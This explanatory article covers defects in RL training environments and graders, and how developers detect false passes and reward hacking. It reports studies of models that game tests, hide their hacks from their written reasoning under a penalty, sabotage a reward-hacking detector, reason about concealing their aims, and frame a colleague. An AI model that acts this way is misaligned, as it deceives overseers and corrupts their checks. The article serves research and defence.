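A buyer can check every prompt and grader in a batch and still receive unusable tasks, because the software that runs them doesn't work. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has spent years reading models' attempts, including for work on RL for Google's Gemini, writes that some vendors sell essentially broken software that crashes at random or under light load.

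Some of these failures teach the model the wrong thing. In one of W's examples, a sales agent uses a simulated customer database that, when busy, returns information several minutes old. The agent makes sensible decisions based on that information, is penalized for them, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Some other environments return a default value when a request takes too long, so the model never learns to retry. Others carry over changes from the previous attempt. W would rather lose an episode than corrupt one, and so wants environments to stop with an error in such cases.

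W's rule of thumb is that if an environment fails more than 5 percent of the time, the developer should fix it before blaming the model. This threshold is separate from the 5 percent limit on faulty tasks in a batch. A batch could contain only well-written tasks and still fail W's test if they all run in one unreliable application. W's threshold comes from experience, not from an experiment, and W gives no figures on how common such failures are.

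The same formula gives the number of runs needed to detect random failures. If an environment fails at random in 5 percent of runs, a single run of the reference solution will probably succeed, but 59 runs have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. The buyer should run many of them at once, since faults like the slow database appear only under load. However, these runs test only the parts of the software that the reference solution uses, and a model may use others.

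### The vendors' side

Buyers cause some of these problems by setting tight deadlines. According to Barber and Denain, one reason to use a large data supplier is that it can staff a project faster than a developer can hire. But the Center for Assessment's *Measure Twice, Cut Once When Developing Large-Scale Assessments* warns that unreasonable schedules create "latent error", meaning that the system makes human mistakes more likely, as when a doctor has to see too many patients. A vendor with two weeks to deliver 1,000 tasks will have to drop something, and may well drop a blind solve that takes days.

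Some developers also seem unwilling to spend their own time on checking. CMLKevin and Sun gathered from employees of Chinese developers that project leads would rather have senior researchers work on capabilities, and that many people consider slowing down development too great a sacrifice. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit these companies' tasks, so they have a reason to describe the gap in checking as large.

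Secrecy makes a vendor's job harder too. Some developers build tasks themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and those who buy tasks may reveal little about how they use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to know whether customers were using environments for RL or to generate examples of good work for the model to copy. A vendor who doesn't know which model will attempt its tasks can't aim for the right pass rate, and one who never hears about an exploit will probably include it in the next batch. To report a fault without sharing transcripts from an unreleased model, the buyer could send only a wrong output that the grader accepts.

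Vendors also have reason to be wary of refunds, because a buyer keeps a copy of every task it rejects and could continue training on it. The contract can require the buyer to delete refunded tasks and can let an independent expert settle disputes.

An open-ended promise that tasks can't be hacked would also be unfair, since a newer model may find exploits that no attacker could find at delivery. The two sides could agree that the vendor will refund any task that the named attacker can exploit, and will charge a fee set in advance to fix exploits that later models find.

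## Monitoring tasks in training, and what undetected defects do

Some faults become apparent only after training has begun. Exam bodies have a milder version of this problem, because a question that has worked well for years can become faulty.

### How exam bodies watch questions in use

A change in a question's difficulty, known as item drift, is one sign of trouble. Suppose 60 percent of 500 candidates answered a question correctly last year and 70 percent of another 500 do so this year. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. If candidates also did better on the other questions, this year's group may be stronger. If only this question became easier, it may have leaked. A question that becomes harder may have gone out of date.

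Anyone who sees a question can pass it on, so exam bodies also limit how often they use each one. This matters most in adaptive tests, where software that always chose the most informative question would show the same few questions to almost everyone. Complaints from candidates reveal other faults, such as the one in the SAT's rolling circle question, which looked fine until three students challenged it.

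In RL, a model is deliberately trained on the same tasks many times, and its pass rate normally rises. But it may memorise the answers. To test for this, a developer can write a second version of a task with different numbers. If the model passes the original 90 percent of the time and the new version 40 percent, it has probably memorised the original answer more than it has learned the method.

A model has no exam board to contact about a faulty task, but it may mention in its transcripts that a file is missing or that two instructions conflict. A developer can search for such remarks, or give the model a tool for reporting broken tasks. Using the tool should not affect the reward, because otherwise the model may learn to report tasks that are merely hard.

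### Signs of a defect during a run

A sudden jump in one task's pass rate may mean that the model has found an exploit, as in a trial on checkpoints. If pass rates jump together on all the tasks that share grading code, that code is the likely cause. A sudden fall may mean that the environment has broken.

If a sound task has a 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm at each check, a run with 10,000 such tasks will produce about 100 false alarms per check. Someone should therefore read the transcripts, starting with the largest jumps.

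Analysing the grader's scores cannot show whether the attempts it accepted are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a paper on RL with verifiable rewards, proves this by comparing two cases. In one, every attempt the grader accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The grader gives the same scores in both, so training and its records are identical. Telling the cases apart requires information from another source, such as an expert's opinion or a second, stricter grader.

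In its reward hacking experiments, EleutherAI gave each coding problem two graders, an exploitable one that supplied the reward and a secure one. The gap between their scores measured how much reward the model got for bad work. In one run, the gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of the gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the weaker tests missed, so a gap doesn't prove that a model is using exploits. EleutherAI also proposed adding easily hackable problems, called canaries, to an evaluation set to give early warning that a model has started to hack, but it has not reported how well they work.

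A stricter grader that is too slow to score every attempt can still check a sample of the accepted ones. If it rejects 12 of 300, probably between 2 and 7 percent of all accepted attempts are false passes, provided the stricter grader is right. An expert should read those 12 before anyone changes the task.

### Google's misapplied penalty

Reading transcripts is less reliable if training has changed what the model writes in them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by taking one without mentioning it.

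Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

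If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have concluded that hacking had fallen slightly.

After Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the other run, although it comes from only two runs.

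A buyer could not have found this defect by inspecting tasks, because it was in how the developer applied the penalty and could have occurred even if every prompt and reference answer were perfect. Google found it only by comparing what the model did with what it wrote as training went on. Developers should make the same comparison and check the submitted work even when the reasoning seems harmless.

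### Wrong solutions in open training sets

Commercial training runs are private, but some developers publish the successful attempts they used to train a model. Rajan audited three such collections for wrong solutions that had passed their tests.

The first was the SWE-smith set described earlier, in which a model reviewer judged 60 of 873 attempts (6.9 percent) to be wrong fixes. A second model, which hadn't seen the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate is 6.4 percent if both reviewers must agree and 10.5 percent if one verdict is enough.

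| Collection | Attempts compared with the reference | Judged wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 | 2.3% |

Rajan used the same method for R2E-Gym, where the second reviewer confirmed 25 of the 26. For Open-SWE-Traces, which NVIDIA released in October 2026, Rajan required two models to call an attempt wrong and then applied a stricter review. Another eight attempts had only one such vote and received no further review. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4 percent, so the difference between the collections is partly due to method.

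No person labelled these attempts, and the models that wrote the scripts and reviewed the results all belong to one family. For SWE-smith, Rajan also left out attempts whose code matched the reference, about 7 percent of those examined. Including them would lower the rate from 6.9 to roughly 6.4 percent. Counting any bugs the scripts missed would raise it.

Some of the wrong fixes were blatant. One detected the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed two security checks from a login system. Others were incomplete, such as one that loaded only 400 of 589 components. In two Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a model could ignore the issue and still pass.

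A developer could afford to run this audit throughout training. The Open-SWE-Traces audit cost $2.51 for 400 attempts, or less than a cent each.

A small share of bad examples can have a large effect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that a model learned to hack when 1 percent of the example solutions used to train it were reward hacks, and that later RL made the hacking more common. The 1 percent isn't directly comparable with Rajan's rates, because many of Rajan's wrong fixes were ordinary mistakes rather than hacks.

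### An experiment with leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether false passes make a model worse by training copies of a small coding model on 250 basic Python problems from the public MBPP set. One group of copies earned its reward from the original tests, about three per problem. The other group earned it from about 105 automatically generated tests per problem instead. Both groups trained for 400 steps on the same problems with the same settings, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

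Before training, Zhang registered the plan and specified that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as unimportant. On 292 new problems, the models trained with the stricter tests did 0.20 points better than those trained with the original tests. The 95 percent upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, so the loss from using the original tests counted as unimportant. During training, though, the models with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward, so a developer watching the reward would have overestimated their progress.

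False passes didn't become more common during training. They made up 14.5 percent of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of the run and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang then trained two other model families for 800 steps and again found no increase, though the result for one was too imprecise to exclude a moderate one.

The models seem to have kept making mistakes they already made before training. Untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on nine of the 11 most persistent problems. On the largest of these problems, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce.

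Zhang also examined all 2,821 attempts by the main model that had passed the original tests and failed the stricter ones. Only about 48 percent were wrong. The rest failed mostly because of faults in the stricter tests, which used invalid inputs, required a particular convention or timed out. A developer who treated every disagreement as a false pass would have counted roughly twice as many false passes as there were.

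The result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short problems, so it is weak evidence about a large agent that works for hours. Zhang also found weaker progress on leaky new problems in one model family, but the difference was reversed in a second family.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues describe conditions under which false passes do far more damage. Let p be the share of attempts that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a correct attempt, the share of all attempts that are correct is:

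correct = p × (1 − q)

Suppose a model starts with p at 50 percent and q at 30 percent, so 35 percent of its attempts are correct. If training raises p to 80 percent and q to 65 percent, the reward rises by 60 percent, but the share of correct attempts falls to 28 percent. This share falls whenever the rise in q reduces it more than the rise in p increases it.

Two things determine whether q rises. The first is how many wrong attempts already earn the reward, because rewarding each one makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts. The second is whether learning to avoid rejected answers also makes exploits more likely. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when 10 percent of accepted attempts were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30 percent were wrong, and fell throughout when 50 percent were wrong.

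Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. A model that copied the hint would therefore always pass with a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent of all the answers were correct.

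The figure shows how bad a model can become while its reward looks excellent. It doesn't estimate what happens with ordinary tasks, because this task was built to be hackable and the model was first trained on equal numbers of correct answers and exploits.

### Misbehaviour outside the task

A larger worry is that a model rewarded for cheating will start to behave badly in other ways, a form of emergent misalignment. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers taught a model about several exploits, either through invented documents or in its prompt, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those exploits. One exploit ended the program before the tests could report a failure.

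Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When asked to help with a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When asked about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned about hiding its real aims. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

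The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came from learning to do something the model treated as forbidden, not from the exploit itself.

Outside researchers have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned to hack in most settings, but their misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the most misaligned runs with hints in the prompt, the rate of misbehaviour averaged only 4 to 6 percent across the tests. Most of the increase came from a few scenarios, including one in which a model could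 frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. One small model framed the colleague 65 percent of the time after learning about the exploits from documents. The largest model showed little change or became better behaved.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Misbehaviour rose only in runs where the model learned to hack. Inoculation prompting prevented the rise, although Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from it. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable did not help. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, but after RL it behaved worse than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

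OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports much less misalignment. The researchers tested a version of o3-mini that hacked and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of hacking. Both scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test. However, a feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active in the GPT-4o version, so the test may have missed a small change.

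### What could reconcile the results

These experiments involved different kinds of false pass. Zhang's models earned rewards for honest mistakes that varied from one attempt to the next. The digit model had one exploit that worked on every prompt, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had a few that worked on many tasks. Training can reinforce a trick that works everywhere far more easily than it can reinforce dozens of unrelated bugs. Zhang also points out that these bugs involve no cheating, which may be why they would not lead to wider misbehaviour.

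The starting rates of false passes and exploits also differ. About 15 percent of the rewarded attempts in Zhang's experiment were false passes, and fewer than that were actually wrong, while half of the accepted examples that the digit model first learned from were exploits. This difference fits the pattern in Moya and colleagues' simulation, although the simulation's thresholds may not apply to other models.

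The harm from scoring errors also depends on whether they are random or consistent, and a faulty software test makes consistent ones. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which random errors in up to 15 percent of scores did little harm, and others by Egashira and colleagues in which consistent false passes could make training collapse.

Accuracy on new problems can also fail to reveal hacking. In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues (*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, 2026), some models hacked 49 to 62 percent of new problems from the coding site LeetCode and others hacked almost none, but the two groups showed no detectable difference in accuracy. This may be because the hacks replaced attempts that would have failed anyway. The small accuracy gap Zhang found therefore can't rule out changes in behaviour that Zhang didn't measure.

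Models differ in how readily they find and learn exploits. Two of the four models in Golechha and colleagues' study failed to learn hacking from documents alone, and EleutherAI's Qwen 3 models learned it very slowly unless told to look for exploits. Current frontier models are much better at finding exploits, so the reassuring results from small models may not apply to them.

For a buyer, an incomplete test that occasionally misses an unintentional bug is probably a minor fault. An exploitable flaw in grading code shared by hundreds of tasks is serious, even if few attempts use it at first.

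### Choosing which passes to audit

A developer who can't run a stricter grader on every accepted attempt has to choose which ones to check, and can make some of those choices before training. Zhang took 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and calculated how often the original tests accepted an answer that the stricter tests rejected (a false pass). On the problems this flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded attempts in training were false passes, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. But attempts made during training exposed false passes on another 74 problems, which the first check had missed mostly because 16 answers were too few.

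Li and colleagues studied how to choose what to check during training. Their method looks at all the attempts at each task together and starts with the tasks that have the fewest passes. A hack does the most damage on these tasks because GRPO reinforces rare passes more strongly. The strength is set by a number called the advantage. In a group of 16 attempts, a lone pass gets an advantage of 3.75, while each pass gets 0.97 if eight attempts pass and 0.25 if 15 do.

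They tested this on LeetCode problems with a 4-billion-parameter model that was already hacking in about a quarter of its attempts. The stricter check examined a third of the passing attempts at each step. Any hack it caught scored below an ordinary failure, by the same margin that a pass scores above one. The table shows the results after 40 steps.

| Passes that the stricter check examined | Hacking in the last ten steps |
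|---|---|
| All passes on a task, starting with tasks that have the fewest | Near zero |
| All passes on a task, with tasks in random order | 36–52% |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% |
| None | 53% |

Checking the rarest passes first also took about half as many checks as either random method, because the number of passes to examine fell as hacking disappeared. In a second environment, it took 28 percent as many checks as a full audit and produced models that were about as accurate.

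The method works only if enough passes are examined. When Li and colleagues examined only 10 percent of passes, hacking stayed above 40 percent, whereas examining 20 percent was enough to remove it. The size of the penalty also mattered. When a caught hack scored the same as an ordinary failure, choosing the tasks with the fewest passes worked no better than choosing at random.

Experts could not do these checks by hand while training runs. The LeetCode model made 256 attempts per step, and a third of the hacks at the first step came to about 20, not counting correct passes. The stricter check therefore has to be software, or perhaps a model, and it can have its own faults. Li and colleagues assumed that theirs was reliable, but warn that training would push a model towards any blind spots in the check. A developer who uses a stricter grader to correct rewards should therefore keep a separate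 check that never affects the reward, to measure whether the corrections are working.
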